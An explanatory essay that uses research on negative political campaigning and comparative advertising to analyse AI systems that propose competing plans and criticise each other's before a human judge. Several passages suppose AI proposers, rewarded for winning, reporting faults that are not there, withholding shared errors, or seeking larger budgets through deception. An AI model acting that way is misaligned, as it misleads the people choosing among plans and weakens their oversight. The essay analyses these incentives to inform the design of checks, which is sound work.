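# Negative campaigning and comparative advertising as precedents for AI systems that criticise rival plans

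## Why a rival's criticism is both useful and suspect

Negative campaigning means criticising an opponent in an election campaign, whether or not the criticism is true or fair. The closest commercial equivalent is comparative advertising, in which a seller compares its product with that of a competitor it identifies. The political practice is old. In a letter attributed to him, Quintus Cicero told his brother Marcus, a candidate for consul in 64 BC, to remind Romans of his opponents' crimes and scandals. In both cases, people hear about an option from someone who benefits if they reject it.

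The same situation arises when several AI systems each propose a plan for the same job and a person, or another model, chooses one. If the systems can criticise each other's plans, the chooser may learn of real flaws that nobody would otherwise have mentioned, or may hear so many complaints that every plan looks bad.

### Three flood plans and a council

In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Eric Drexler argues for dividing the work of advanced AI into roles, rather than picturing a single agent that makes its own, possibly unreadable, plans and then acts on them. People state a goal as a prompt, and several generative models (systems, such as large language models, that produce varied outputs) each write plans. Separate critics help to select one, and most of the plans are discarded. Other AI agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, under schedules and budgets, while independent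 monitors watch the results and prompt revisions. The division is by role, not by machine, so large and highly capable models could fill any or all of the roles. Drexler thinks the pattern suits long jobs that need many skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug, better than it suits driving a car.

Suppose a city council has to protect a low-lying district from flooding and asks three AI systems for a plan each. The first plan is a wall along the river, the second relies on pumps and wider drains, and the third restores wetland upstream and buys out the lowest streets. Each system is a proposer, which means it submits a plan and gains if the council picks it, perhaps because its developer earns a fee or because training rewards it for winning. The council is the judge. After it votes, other AI systems place the contracts and schedule the works.

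In Drexler's scheme the critics are independent of the proposers, and a critic with no plan in the race has no obvious reason to favour one. Letting the wall proposer criticise the pump plan gives that up. What the council gets in exchange is a critic that has just worked through the same river, the same rainfall records and the same budget, and is well placed to notice that the pumps will lose power in exactly the storms they are for. The prospect of winning rewards it for looking hard. Unfortunately the same prospect rewards it for reporting a fault that isn't there. (Debate, a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, has the same feature.)

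A commenter on Drexler's post worried more generally that even if every component mostly does what people intend, there is "immense optimization pressure for getting a larger budget". Another replied that the pressure instead discourages deception, since every deceptive output is logged and people stop using a model once they catch it deceiving them. The reply seems right for claims that somebody eventually checks. But false criticism of a rejected plan is harder to catch than a false promise about an adopted one, because a council that rejects the pump plan may never find out whether the pumps would have failed.

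### What counts as negative, and to whom

Political scientists use "negative" as a descriptive term. Allen and Stevens (2015), in *What is Negative about Negative Advertisements?*, collect the standard definitions, including John Geer's, which covers any criticism of the opposition and any reason to vote against it. They note that researchers now seem to agree on keeping value judgements out of the definition and treating whether negativity does harm as an empirical question. By this definition, the wall proposer goes negative when it correctly points out that pumps need electricity.

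Researchers agree on the definition of negative advertising but not on how much of it there is. Allen and Stevens report that 83% of prominent advertisements in the 1988 US presidential election were negative under a scheme that counts any advertisement containing a pejorative statement about the opponent. Another scheme, based on whether the advertisement focuses on the sponsor or the opponent, gave a figure of 37%. The two schemes used different sets of advertisements, so the coding rules don't explain the whole gap. Allen and Stevens also had the same coders apply five schemes to the same 531 advertisements from 2008 and got mostly the same findings, but they still warn researchers to choose a scheme carefully.

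The Wesleyan Media Project (2026), which tracks American political advertising, counted broadcast airings in the federal races of autumn 2024. Of about 1.3 million airings that candidates alone sponsored, 29% were purely negative and another 37% were "contrast" advertisements, which compare the candidates. The negative share therefore rises from 29% to 66% if contrast advertisements are counted as negative.

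*Rethinking the Concept of Negativity* (Lipsitz and Geer, 2017) concludes that many citizens define "negative" as unfair. Lipsitz and Geer showed 28 advertisements from the 2012 presidential campaign to a sample of 17,400 Americans and to nearly 100 scholars of American politics. The two groups' ratings diverged because the citizens' ratings depended partly on their partisan loyalty and on whether they thought an advertisement was fair and truthful. The citizens' own perceptions also predicted whether they took part in the election much better than the scholars' ratings did.

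According to Wikisum's summary of the 2003 paper *Why is research on the effects of negative campaigning so inconclusive*, Lee Sigelman and Mark Kugler compared voters' impressions of three 1998 campaigns for state governor with a coding of the news coverage and television advertisements. Voters disagreed with one another and with the coders about how negative a campaign had been. However, The Journalist's Resource, which summarises research for reporters, describes findings in which many voters called a campaign negative but also believed it was giving them truthful information.

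This matters to anyone who writes rules for AI proposers. Suppose the council forbids "negative" comments, using the word as many citizens do, but software enforces the ban using the researchers' definition. The software would remove the true warning about the pumps along with the smears.

Three more terms come from commerce: comparative advertising, disparagement and puffery. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, defined the first in its *Statement of Policy Regarding Comparative Advertising* (1979). The advertisement must compare brands on price or on "objectively measurable attributes" and identify the other brand by name or by some other distinctive sign. "Our wall protects each house for half the cost of the pump plan" would qualify. Disparagement is any statement that lowers a rival's standing, and the FTC allows it as long as it is truthful and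 not deceptive. Puffery is a vague or exaggerated boast that nobody can check, such as "the smartest flood plan in the world". An attack can also be too vague to check, for example if the wetland proposer calls the wall "yesterday's thinking".

### How much a criticism tells the judge

When a rival criticises a plan, how much the council should change its opinion depends on how often rivals criticise plans that have nothing wrong with them. The amount can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

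Say that 20% of plans have a serious flaw, and that at least one rival criticises 80% of the flawed ones. Say also that rivals criticise 10% of the sound plans as if they were flawed. That last figure is the false-alarm rate. Then

$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{criticism}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.16}{0.24} \approx 67\%$$

In a hypothetical set of 100 plans, 20 have a flaw and 80 are sound. Rivals criticise 16 of the flawed plans and 8 of the sound ones, so two-thirds of the criticised plans (16 of 24) are flawed. A lack of criticism is also informative, since only 4 of the other 76 plans, or about 5%, have a flaw.

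Now let the rivals criticise 70% of sound plans and leave everything else alone.

| | False-alarm rate 10% | False-alarm rate 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that draw criticism, out of 100 | 24 | 72 |
| Chance of a flaw, given criticism | 67% | 22% |
| Chance of a flaw, given silence | 5% | 14% |
| Chance that all three of the council's plans draw criticism | 1% | 37% |

The last row assumes that the three plans are independent. The rivals catch the same number of real flaws in both columns. In the second, however, a criticism barely changes the council's initial estimate of 20%, and all three plans are criticised more than a third of the time. At a false-alarm rate of 80%, criticism would carry no information, because flawed and sound plans would draw it equally often.

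Nothing in the arrangement itself keeps the rate of unfounded attacks low. If a proposer loses nothing by criticising and the council believes even some of the criticism, the proposer does best by attacking every rival plan. A sound plan is also more likely to draw an unfounded attack when it has more rivals. If each rival independently attacks a sound plan 10% of the time, a plan with two rivals draws at least one unfounded attack 19% of the time, and a plan with nine rivals 61%. With more rivals, however, the council could count the critics instead of only noting whether there is one.

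The council also has to know how often the rival criticises sound plans. If it assumes a rate of 70% when the true rate is 10%, it will put the chance that a criticised plan is flawed at 22% instead of 67%, and it will approve plans it should have sent back. The opposite mistake makes it reject good plans.

This toy model's main simplification is to treat criticism as a yes or no, whereas real criticism contains claims that can sometimes be checked. If the wall proposer claims that the pumps have no backup generators, an engineer can check the plan. Drexler expects plans in his scheme to be readable, at least by the systems that must carry them out, and regards a poorly explained plan as a good candidate for rejection. The council can tolerate a fairly high false-alarm rate when claims are easy to check, but it has little besides the critic's record to go on when the dispute is about how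 a river will behave in thirty years.

### Four effects and a common scale

An attack can have several effects at once, and a study that measures only one of them may mislead. Suppose the wall proposer has just criticised the pump plan. A researcher could test what the councillors now believe about the plans and whether it is correct. She could also measure the change in their opinion of the pump plan, which is the target effect. Their opinion of the wall plan may matter too, because people sometimes think less of an attacker for attacking, which is called backlash. Spillover is the effect on options not involved in the attack, such as the wetland plan. Finally, she could ask whether the councillors still trust the process enough to adopt any plan.

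Election researchers sort their findings in a broadly similar way. *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, 2007) pooled 294 findings from 111 studies and sorted the outcomes into three groups: memory, interest and knowledge; feelings about the target and the attacker, and voting intentions; and wider consequences such as turnout and trust in government. It left out product advertising, which has its own literature.

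Researchers use different rating scales, such as a seven-point scale or a scale from 0 to 100, so pooling their studies requires a common unit. The usual one is the standardised effect, *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average. Suppose councillors who read the attack rate the pump plan at 54 out of 100 on average, those who didn't rate it at 60, and the standard deviation is 20. Then *d* is −0.3. A drop of 0.45 on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 also gives −0.3, so the two results can be averaged.

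Lau and colleagues estimate that negative messages are more memorable than positive ones by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, which they call moderate. If memory scores follow a bell curve, the typical person who saw a negative message remembered it better than about 61% of those who saw a positive one remembered theirs. Even this effect was reliably above zero only under some of their statistical adjustments.

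A standardised effect doesn't measure whether the criticism was correct. The effect for the pump plan would be −0.3 whether the pumps were defective or sound. This is most likely to mislead when the effect is on trust, because lower trust sounds harmful in itself, but it isn't harmful if it was deserved. Alessandro Nai, in *Why We Need to Pay Attention (Again) to Negative Campaigning*, thinks attack politics is probably harmful on the whole, but grants that attacks exposing corruption or abuse of power can be morally right. Distrust is warranted when it falls on bad options rather than on good and bad alike.

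In the toy model, a council that knows the false-alarm rate is 10% hears the rivals' criticism and then gives the flawed plans, on average, a 54% chance of being flawed and the sound plans 11%. Its average suspicion across all 100 plans is still 20%, but the criticism has shifted suspicion from the sound plans to the flawed ones. If the council knows the rate is 70%, the average is again 20%, but the flawed plans are at 21% and the sound ones at 20%, so it has learned almost nothing. If the council believes the rate is 10% when it is really 70%, the criticism does harm by raising its average suspicion to 49%, although only one plan in five is flawed.

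A fall in average trust is therefore ambiguous by itself. The council may have believed many false alarms, or it may have been too trusting at first, assuming that one plan in twenty was flawed when one in five was. Telling these apart requires knowing which options were bad. Researchers who study real elections seldom agree on that, but those who experiment with AI proposers can plant the flaws beforehand.

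## What attacks do to their targets and their authors

An attack benefits the attacker if it lowers the rival's standing by more than the attacker's own. For elections, the usual evidence is a 2007 meta-analysis by Lau and colleagues, which pools the results of other studies. Many professionals thought it was obvious that attacks work. Lau and colleagues quote a Republican congressman who reasoned that if positive advertisements moved voters as much as negative ones, there would be more of them.

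### Pooling 294 findings

Researchers often don't publish null results, so a review of published papers alone would tend to overstate effects. Lau and colleagues therefore asked about 275 scholars for new and unpublished work, and collected conference papers. They included only findings that compared negative advertisements or campaigns with positive, neutral or less negative ones. An effect of zero therefore means that attacking worked no better than the alternative, not that voters ignored the attack.

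They corrected the averages in two steps, first weighting each finding by the number of people behind it. In a 1994 experiment, 451 prospective jurors saw advertisements for invented state senate candidates, and attacks lowered liking for the target by 1.40 standard deviations, a very large effect. A study of 6,110 people's views of real US Senate candidates found the same effect to be about 0.05. The simple average of the two is about 0.73, but weighting them by size lowers it to 0.14. Many of the most extreme results came from small studies, which is the main reason the uncorrected figures for liking and votes are larger.

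The second step corrects for imprecise questions. If people answer a question erratically, the extra scatter raises the standard deviation and makes the standardised effect look smaller than it is. The correction increases both the estimate and its margin of error. Most studies didn't report how reliable their questions were, so Lau and colleagues had to assume values, and they admit the adjustments were "somewhat arbitrary".

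The table gives all 13 outcomes in standard deviations. A positive figure for the target means people liked the target less, which is what the attacker wants. Political efficacy is people's sense that they can influence politics.

| Outcome | Findings | Uncorrected | Fully corrected | Reliably different from zero after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for the advertisement | 21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | Yes |
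| Interest in the campaign | 10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | No |
| Knowledge about the campaign | 15 | 0.05 | 0.07 | Yes |
| Liking for the target (positive helps the attacker) | 31 | 0.29 | 0.14 | Yes, barely |
| Liking for the attacker | 40 | −0.37 | −0.21 | Yes |
| Liking for the attacker relative to the target | 10 | −0.28 | −0.13 | No |
| Intention to vote for the attacker | 27 | −0.03 | −0.02 | No |
| Actual vote for the attacker | 16 | −0.14 | −0.04 | No |
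| Intended turnout | 21 | −0.08 | −0.02 | No |
| Actual turnout | 36 | −0.01 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Political efficacy | 21 | −0.05 | −0.04 | Yes |
| Trust in government | 11 | −0.07 | −0.07 | Yes |
| Public mood | 10 | −0.15 | −0.04 | No |

Suppose the councillors rate the plans out of 100, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the wall proposer's attack on the pump plan had these average effects, the pump plan would lose about 3 points and the wall plan about 4.

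The evidence that attacks hurt the attacker is stronger than the evidence that they hurt the target. The estimated loss to the attacker is reliable at every stage. The estimated loss to the target falls to an unreliable 0.11 after the first correction and only just reaches the threshold for reliability after the second, which depends on assumed values.

The two figures come from different sets of studies, so subtracting one from the other doesn't reliably show whether attackers lose on balance. Only ten studies compared liking for both candidates. Their average of −0.13 has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 0.27, so the true average could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.66 and 0.40. Lau and colleagues therefore decline to say that attacks hurt attackers more than targets. The Polarization Research Lab, which reviews this literature and later work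 for a general audience, does tell candidates that any loss in the opponent's base will generally come with a similar or greater loss in their own. That may be right, but these ten studies can't establish it.

The estimate for actual votes is much more precise, at −0.04 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.03. For a choice between two evenly matched candidates, 0.04 standard deviations is about two percentage points, so the plausible range is roughly from a loss of five points to a gain of one. This conversion is rough because some of the studies used official vote totals, not individual votes. Attacking probably doesn't win many more votes than staying positive, but a gain of one point would decide some elections.

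Another theory is that attacks work by keeping the opponent's supporters at home. An influential 1994 study estimated that negative campaigning cut turnout by 5%. But when Lau and colleagues combined all 57 findings on intended and actual turnout, the corrected average effect was 0.02 toward higher turnout, which was not reliably different from zero.

An attack may even help its target by making people curious. *(How) did attack advertisements increase Affordable Care Act enrollments?* examines advertising against the 2010 US law that expanded health insurance. States with more spending on negative advertisements in the 2014 midterm campaign had higher enrolment. In a randomised experiment with 300 people, attacks on the law and on national school standards led participants to look for more information, and their support rose as they learned more. Other differences between the states could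 explain the enrolment result, and the experiment was small. Still, a flood plan is more like a health insurance law than like a candidate, and a councillor who reads the pump plan because of an attack may end up liking it.

### Fifty-nine experiments in one election

The studies in the 2007 review used different advertisements, participants and methods, so it is hard to tell whether attacks work in some circumstances and fail in others. To address this problem, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck repeated the same experiment throughout the 2016 US presidential campaign for *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020). In each of 29 weeks, they randomly assigned a sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans to watch either current campaign advertisements or a placebo advertisement for car insurance. The participants then rated the candidates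 and said how they would vote. The 59 experiments tested 49 advertisements on 34,000 people.

On average, an advertisement moved opinion of the candidate it was about in the intended direction by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not reliably different from zero. The comparison was with a car insurance advertisement, so these figures measure the effect of seeing one more political advertisement, not the advantage of attacking over self-promotion.

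Coppock and colleagues conclude that attack advertisements worked about as well as promotional ones. The two kinds were almost equally effective at changing opinion of the candidate, while attacks had a 2.8 percentage point advantage in changing voting intentions, with a standard error of 1.6. That advantage falls short of the usual threshold for significance, but it is large next to the average effect of 0.7, so attacks may win somewhat more votes. The ratings covered only the candidate whom the advertisement praised or attacked, so they couldn't detect backlash against the attacker. The voting question could detect it at least in part, since someone who turns against the attacker is less likely to vote for him.

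The experiments also show how publication bias can mislead. If journals had published only the statistically significant results, readers would have seen four, and in three of those the advertisement backfired. Theorists could then have invented reasons for the backfiring, even though most of the variation was what chance produces in samples of this size.

A small average effect could still hide large effects on particular groups. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* makes this criticism of research on digital campaigns, citing a large field experiment that found no average effect but clear differences between subgroups. Coppock and colleagues looked for such differences and found that even the largest subgroup effects were small. Democrats responded more to pro-Democratic advertisements than to pro-Republican ones, but Republicans showed no matching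 pattern. Coppock and colleagues didn't test targeting by personality or interest in politics, or the effect of an entire campaign's advertising.

Hewitt et al. (2024) obtained the complete archive of Swayable, a platform campaigns use to test their advertisements in randomised surveys. The archive holds 146 experiments from 2018 and 2020, with 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. The advertisements differed slightly but meaningfully in how persuasive they were, and common theories about what makes an advertisement persuasive didn't help much in predicting which would do better. What worked in one context often didn't work in another.

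### Comparisons between products

Comparative advertising seems to benefit its sponsors more. Grewal and Kavanoor (1997), in *Comparative versus noncomparative advertising*, pooled earlier studies and found that comparative advertisements attracted more attention, raised awareness of the brand and the message, and led people to process the message more. They also improved attitudes to the sponsor's brand and increased intentions to buy and purchases. But people found the source less believable and liked the advertisement less. Comparative advertisers therefore seem to face something much like backlash, but on these results it doesn't cancel the gain.

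The size of the advantage depended on the two brands' market positions, the content of the message and whether the advertisement included something to make it more credible. New brands that compared themselves with established ones appeared to gain most. Results also differed between studies that asked people for their opinion of the sponsor's brand by itself and studies that asked how it compared with the rival. A council choosing among three flood plans is making the second kind of judgement.

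*A Comparative and Cumulative Meta-Analysis of Advertising Appeals* (Hornik and Miniero, 2010) gives a rough estimate of the effect of comparative advertising. It pooled 703 studies of seven advertising techniques. The average correlation between using a comparison and getting a favourable response was 0.18, which corresponds to a standardised effect of about 0.37. Sex (0.43) and humour (0.37) had higher correlations, and the other four techniques had lower ones. According to WARC, a marketing research service, a later review of 1,200 reports by Hornik and other colleagues ranked the top techniques in the same order.

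The figure of 0.37 is probably too high for ordinary buyers. It combines persuasion with liking for the advertisement, and Hornik and Miniero found that students, who are convenient to recruit, responded to comparisons more strongly than the general public did. Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025) warn that pooled estimates in marketing can mislead unless corrected for bias, and their own corrections lowered the benchmark for the effectiveness of advertising as a whole. However, the unpublished studies in Hornik and Miniero's collection had slightly larger effects than the published ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if weak results tended to go unpublished.

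At least one experiment found no advantage for comparative advertising. In *Comparative advertising effectiveness in Latin America*, Manzur, Uribe and colleagues (2012) tested advertisements in Chile with no comparison, an indirect comparison or a direct comparison. They also varied whether people cared much about the type of product and whether the sponsor led its market. Neither kind of comparison beat the plain advertisement, and the sponsor's market position made no difference. The researchers suggest that comparisons were unfamiliar in Latin America and that people there found negative messages hard to believe. One null result doesn't overturn a meta-analysis, but it suggests that the advantage depends on an audience that accepts comparison as a normal way to sell things.

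Comparative advertisements help sell products, but attacks don't clearly help candidates win elections. One likely reason is that sponsors of comparative advertisements usually say something good about themselves. "Our wall protects each house for half the cost of the pump plan" gives the council a reason to choose the wall, whereas "the pumps will fail" gives it only a reason to reject the pumps. Many voters also have a party loyalty that no advertisement will shift, while most shoppers have no comparable loyalty to a detergent.

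### What makes an attack rebound

In the 2005 election for governor of New Jersey, one advertisement featured criticism of the Democratic candidate by his former wife. According to Lau and colleagues, it backfired on the Republican and helped turn a close race into a runaway Democratic victory. The consultants who produced it had also made the 2004 "Swift Boat" advertisements, which many people regard as a triumph of attack politics. Evidently even experienced consultants can't always predict which attacks will backfire.

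Researchers can't explain very well why the effects of attacks vary. Lau and colleagues tested whether the medium, the number of advertisements, the type of participant and several other features accounted for the variation, but none had a consistent influence on liking for the target or the attacker. *Negative Campaigns, Negative Votes?* (2025) notes that few researchers have examined the mechanisms behind the effects of negative campaigns. The findings below therefore come mostly from single studies in the 2007 pool and are suggestive at best.

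People seem to judge attacks more harshly when they are uncivil. In an experiment with 1,748 people, Deborah Brooks and John Geer showed advertisements for an invented congressional candidate. Participants rated civil attacks 0.14 standard deviations below positive messages for fairness and informativeness, and uncivil attacks 0.51 below. They were rating the advertisements rather than the candidate behind them, but an attack that people consider unfair may well provoke a backlash. Even so, the uncivil attacks slightly raised people's intention to vote.

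Attacking first may hurt a candidate. One study of 25 heavily negative Senate campaigns in 1986 compared the results with projections from before the attacks began, and the candidate who started the attacks did worse than projected in 18 of them. However, the researchers had to judge for themselves whether each campaign had "worked", and a candidate who starts attacking may know of trouble that the projections missed. In an experiment with Virginia voters and fictional candidates, even candidates who were answering an attack did 0.16 standard deviations worse than those who stayed positive.

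Kim Fridkin and Patrick Kenney's 2004 study of 97 Senate races offers little evidence that voters forgive an attack on a rival's policies more readily than one on his character. Attacks on issues lowered liking for the target by 0.03 standard deviations and attacks on character by 0.07, while either kind lowered liking for the attacker by between 0.01 and 0.05. The differences are too small to base advice on. The audience may matter more than the topic. The Polarization Research Lab, citing a 2011 paper by the same two researchers, says attacks lower opinion of the target mainly among a small group of people who are open to negativity.

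Party loyalty may also protect an attacker. Stephen Ansolabehere and Shanto Iyengar showed 2,216 people in southern California local news programmes with real candidates' advertisements in the commercial breaks. Going negative lowered intentions to vote for the attacker by 0.14 standard deviations in primary elections, where the candidates belong to the same party, but raised them by 0.10 in general elections. Coppock and colleagues also estimated that advertisements were more effective in the general election than in the primaries, though the difference wasn't statistically reliable. If loyalty explains this pattern, an attacker should have less protection when the judge has no favourite, as may be the case for a city council choosing between a wall and a set of pumps.

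A candidate can also try to avoid blame by letting somebody else attack. Candidates for federal office in the United States must appear in their own advertisements and say that they approve the message, and Lau and colleagues suggest that this rule may have moved attacks to parties and independent groups. The available figures show outside groups attacking more than candidates do. The Polarization Research Lab reports that 69% of $2.1 billion spent on the 2022 midterms went to attacks, and the article it cites is about spending by outside groups. In the Wesleyan Media Project's count for autumn 2024, 29% of the airings that candidates alone sponsored were purely negative. The gap is wide, although the two figures measure different things in different years.

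It is less clear whether leaving attacks to outside groups spares candidates the backlash. If it did, the groups' advertisements should win more votes than the candidates' own, but Coppock and colleagues found that they were no more effective. That comparison is a weak test, however, because it included promotional advertisements, which provoke little backlash.

### Why campaigns attack anyway

Campaigns attack less than people think. Lau and colleagues report that, in careful counts, attacks made up 30% to 40% of campaign messages. People overestimate the share because they remember attacks better, and they also remember the attacks that seemed to succeed. The standard example is the 1988 presidential election, in which George H. W. Bush came from behind to beat Michael Dukakis after a series of notorious advertisements. According to John Geer, however, Bush had overtaken Dukakis before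 the attacks started.

Consultants may also overestimate how well attacks work. A candidate usually has one or two positive themes, which need little work once chosen, but the campaign may test many different attacks with small groups of voters. Lau and colleagues speculate that consultants therefore spend most of their time on attacks and give them too much credit when the candidate wins.

Campaigns may be right to attack despite the near-zero averages. If attacks and self-promotion work equally well, a campaign loses nothing by using both. The two may look equal because campaigns choose sensibly between them. Suppose a candidate's first attack reveals the opponent's worst weakness, and each later attack is worth less than the one before. The candidate should keep attacking until another attack is worth no more than another positive advertisement. A researcher who compares the two at that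 point will find no difference, even though the first attack was well worth making. Election results can also make attacks look worse than they are, because losing candidates have more reason to attack. Researchers try to adjust for this, but they can't observe everything a campaign knows about its prospects.

Small effects can also add up. The 0.7-point effect in the experiments by Coppock and colleagues came from one extra advertisement in a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands. Residents of battleground states see far more political advertising than other Americans but responded about as much, which suggests that the effect of one more advertisement doesn't shrink quickly as the total grows. Coppock and colleagues therefore think campaigns may be right to spend heavily on television, since a small effect can decide a close election.

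Coppock and colleagues estimate that the true effects of advertisements on voting intentions average 0.7 percentage points, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. If those effects follow a bell curve, about one advertisement in six has an effect of more than 2.7 points. A campaign that tests its advertisements and airs only the best, as Swayable's customers can, may do noticeably better than the average, although some of the advertisements that score highest in any round of tests will have done so by luck.

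Attacks are most favourable to the attacker when there are only two candidates, because a voter who abandons the target can only switch to the attacker or stay at home. With three or more candidates, that voter may choose one who stayed out of the fight, while the attacker still bears the whole backlash.

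## Whether attacks and comparisons inform or mislead

Most experiments on advertising can't show whether attacks leave people better informed, because nobody knows which candidate or product deserved the lower rating. Economists avoid this problem by building models in which they set the facts, then working out what rivals would choose to reveal and what a sensible audience would conclude.

### When rivals bring out the facts

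Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, study a decision-maker who relies on people with a stake in the result. These people can withhold information, but they can't get away with lying, because the decision-maker can verify anything they reveal.

The decision-maker may not need rivals. Suppose only the pump proposer speaks, and it can prove how reliable its pumps are on a scale from 0 to 100. The council initially thinks every score is equally likely. If the proposer kept quiet about any score below 60, the council would take silence to mean about 30. A proposer with a score of 50 would then do better to prove it. Once any proposer with a score above 30 would speak up, the council takes silence to mean about 15, so a proposer with a score above 15 would speak up too. This continues until only a proposer with a score of zero has no reason to speak.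 Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each made a version of this argument in 1981.

The argument holds only if the council knows that a reliability score exists, that the proposer has it, and that the proposer would show it if it were good. A council that never thinks about reliability will learn nothing from the proposer's silence about it. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition doesn't generally protect a naive or poorly informed decision-maker, but that it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, the condition for everything to come out is that at least one party wants the truth known, whatever it is.

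The wall and pump proposers seem to meet this condition. The wall proposer has reason to tell the council if the pumps will lose power in a storm, and the pump proposer has reason to tell it if the pumps have good backup generators. But suppose all three flood plans rely on the same rainfall forecast, which is too low. A proposer that exposes the error also damages its own plan, so it may have reason to keep quiet unless it predicts that its rivals' plans will suffer more. Competition is therefore much better at exposing differences between plans than mistakes they share. An independent critic, like those in Drexler's scheme, doesn't have this reason to keep quiet.

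Adding informants doesn't always help either. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) find that if hiding or falsifying information is costly, then under some conditions each informant reveals more when the others do. If proving a fact is costly, each may reveal less because the others are revealing more, and an additional informant can leave the decision-maker worse off. An engineering study of a rival's pumps is expensive, so a council with nine proposers might get fewer such studies than it expects.

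None of this holds if the council can't verify claims. A proposer with a score of zero would announce a score of 100, and the council could no longer infer anything from a proposer's silence.

### What an attack reveals about the attacker

Campaigns have limited time and audiences have limited patience, so a candidate who attacks a rival gives up a chance to praise himself. In *A rational choice model of informative positive and negative campaigning* (2003), published in 2006 as *Informative Positive and Negative Campaigning*, Polborn and Yi ask what voters should infer from that choice.

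In the model, each candidate has one quality he can prove himself, such as his experience or the merits of his platform, and one that only his opponent can credibly provide information about, such as his integrity. A candidate can't prove that he has no scandals, because there are too many possible ones to rule out, but his opponent can reveal one if it exists. Each candidate knows everything and can send one message, which must be true. Candidate 1 can reveal his own provable quality, $w_1$, or his opponent's hidden quality, $v_2$. Voters then use Bayes' rule to estimate whatever he left out.

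If voters initially consider all values within a range equally likely, candidate 1 attacks when

$$v_2^{\max} - v_2 > w_1 - w_1^{\min}$$

In words, he attacks if his opponent falls further short of the best possible score than he himself rises above the worst possible one.

Suppose the wall's value for money and the pumps' reliability each lie between 0 and 100, and the council starts by guessing 50 for both. If the wall scores 30 and the pumps score 40, the pumps are 60 points below the maximum and the wall is only 30 above the minimum, so the wall proposer attacks the pumps. The council learns that the pumps score 40. It also infers that the wall scores less than 60, since the proposer would otherwise have praised the wall, and it lowers its estimate of the wall from 50 to 30. If the wall had scored 70, the proposer would have praised it, and the council would have raised its estimate of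 the pumps to 65, because the proposer would have attacked the pumps if they scored below 30.

Backlash may therefore arise because voters infer that an attacker had nothing better to say about himself, rather than because they resent the attack. In the model, an attack can also improve opinion of its target. If the wall scores 10 and the pumps score 60, attacking is still the wall proposer's best choice, even though it raises the council's estimate of the pumps from 50 to 60, because revealing the wall's score would be worse. Polborn and Yi note that both patterns appear in an earlier review by Lau and other colleagues. Attacks lowered liking for the sponsor in 19 studies and raised it in 3, while they lowered liking for the target in 9 and raised it in 5.

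An attack needn't be a sign of weakness, though. Li and Li (2013), in *Misinformation*, assume that candidates have private but imperfect information about themselves and their rivals, and that a more informative campaign costs more. In their model, a strong candidate attacks if attacking is where his advantage over a weak candidate is greatest. This happens when he can lower voters' opinion of his rival more effectively than he can raise their opinion of himself. A council that always treated criticism as a sign of weakness would sometimes penalise the best plan.

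A candidate may also attack just to change the subject. In the model in *Campaign Rhetoric and the Hide-&-Seek Game* (Bhattacharya, 2016), when one candidate promotes himself and his rival attacks him, the debate is about the first candidate and voters learn only his quality. The rival may be attacking to expose a bad candidate or to keep attention away from himself. If the council spends the whole evening on the pumps' power supply, it will learn about the pumps but may never ask what happens when water comes over the wall.

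Polborn and Yi also compare elections in which candidates may attack their opponents and elections in which they must promote themselves. For each, they calculate the winner's average quality at different degrees of uncertainty about the hidden quality. The table restates their results as a percentage of the improvement that perfectly informed voters would achieve over choosing by coin toss.

| Range of the hidden quality, compared with the provable one | Campaigns that are attacks | Improvement if attacks are allowed | Improvement if candidates must promote themselves |
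|---|---|---|---|
| Half as wide | 25% | 92% | 90% |
| Equal | 50% | 86% | 71% |
| Twice as wide | 75% | 92% | 45% |
| Five times as wide | 90% | 98% | 20% |

Banning attacks does little harm when candidates can prove most of what matters about themselves, but a great deal when only a rival can reveal it. Voters can also dislike each attack they see and still benefit from allowing attacks. An attack is usually bad news about both candidates, but a ban would hide that information without improving either candidate.

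However, allowing attacks doesn't produce the best possible campaign. Polborn and Yi construct another rule for when to attack and when to praise, which leads to the same number of attacks but selects better winners. When the two ranges are equal, it raises the improvement from 86% to 94%. Candidates in this model attack in the wrong cases, rather than too often or too rarely, because they choose the message that helps them instead of the one that is most informative to voters.

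With three or more candidates, Polborn and Yi expect fewer attacks than would be best for voters. If the wall proposer exposes a fault in the pump plan, the wetland proposer benefits without doing any work, so each proposer would rather promote its own plan and leave the attack to somebody else. This is an informal argument, not a result of their model, and it applies only to true attacks, since inventing a fault takes no research.

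### Facts a favourite would rather leave out

Anderson and Renault (2006), in *Comparative Advertising*, ask when a comparison tells buyers something that they wouldn't otherwise learn. Two firms sell rival products, and a buyer's gain from product $i$ is

$$u_i = q_i - p_i + r_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the product's quality, which everyone agrees on, $p_i$ is its price, and $r_i$ is how well it suits that particular buyer. Buyers know the quality and the price, but they learn only from advertising how well a product suits them. The firms first decide what to reveal and then set their prices.

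Suppose a strong firm's product is worth $10 more to the average buyer than a weak firm's. Individual tastes add or subtract up to $1 for each product, with every value equally likely, and production costs nothing. If buyers don't know how well either product suits them, the strong firm charges $10 and sells to everyone. If they learn how well one product suits them, the strong firm has to charge $9 to keep the buyer who most favours the weak product. If they learn this about both, it would have to charge $8 to keep everyone, but by Anderson and Renault's formulas it prefers to charge about $8.67 and lose 2.5% of buyers to the weak firm.

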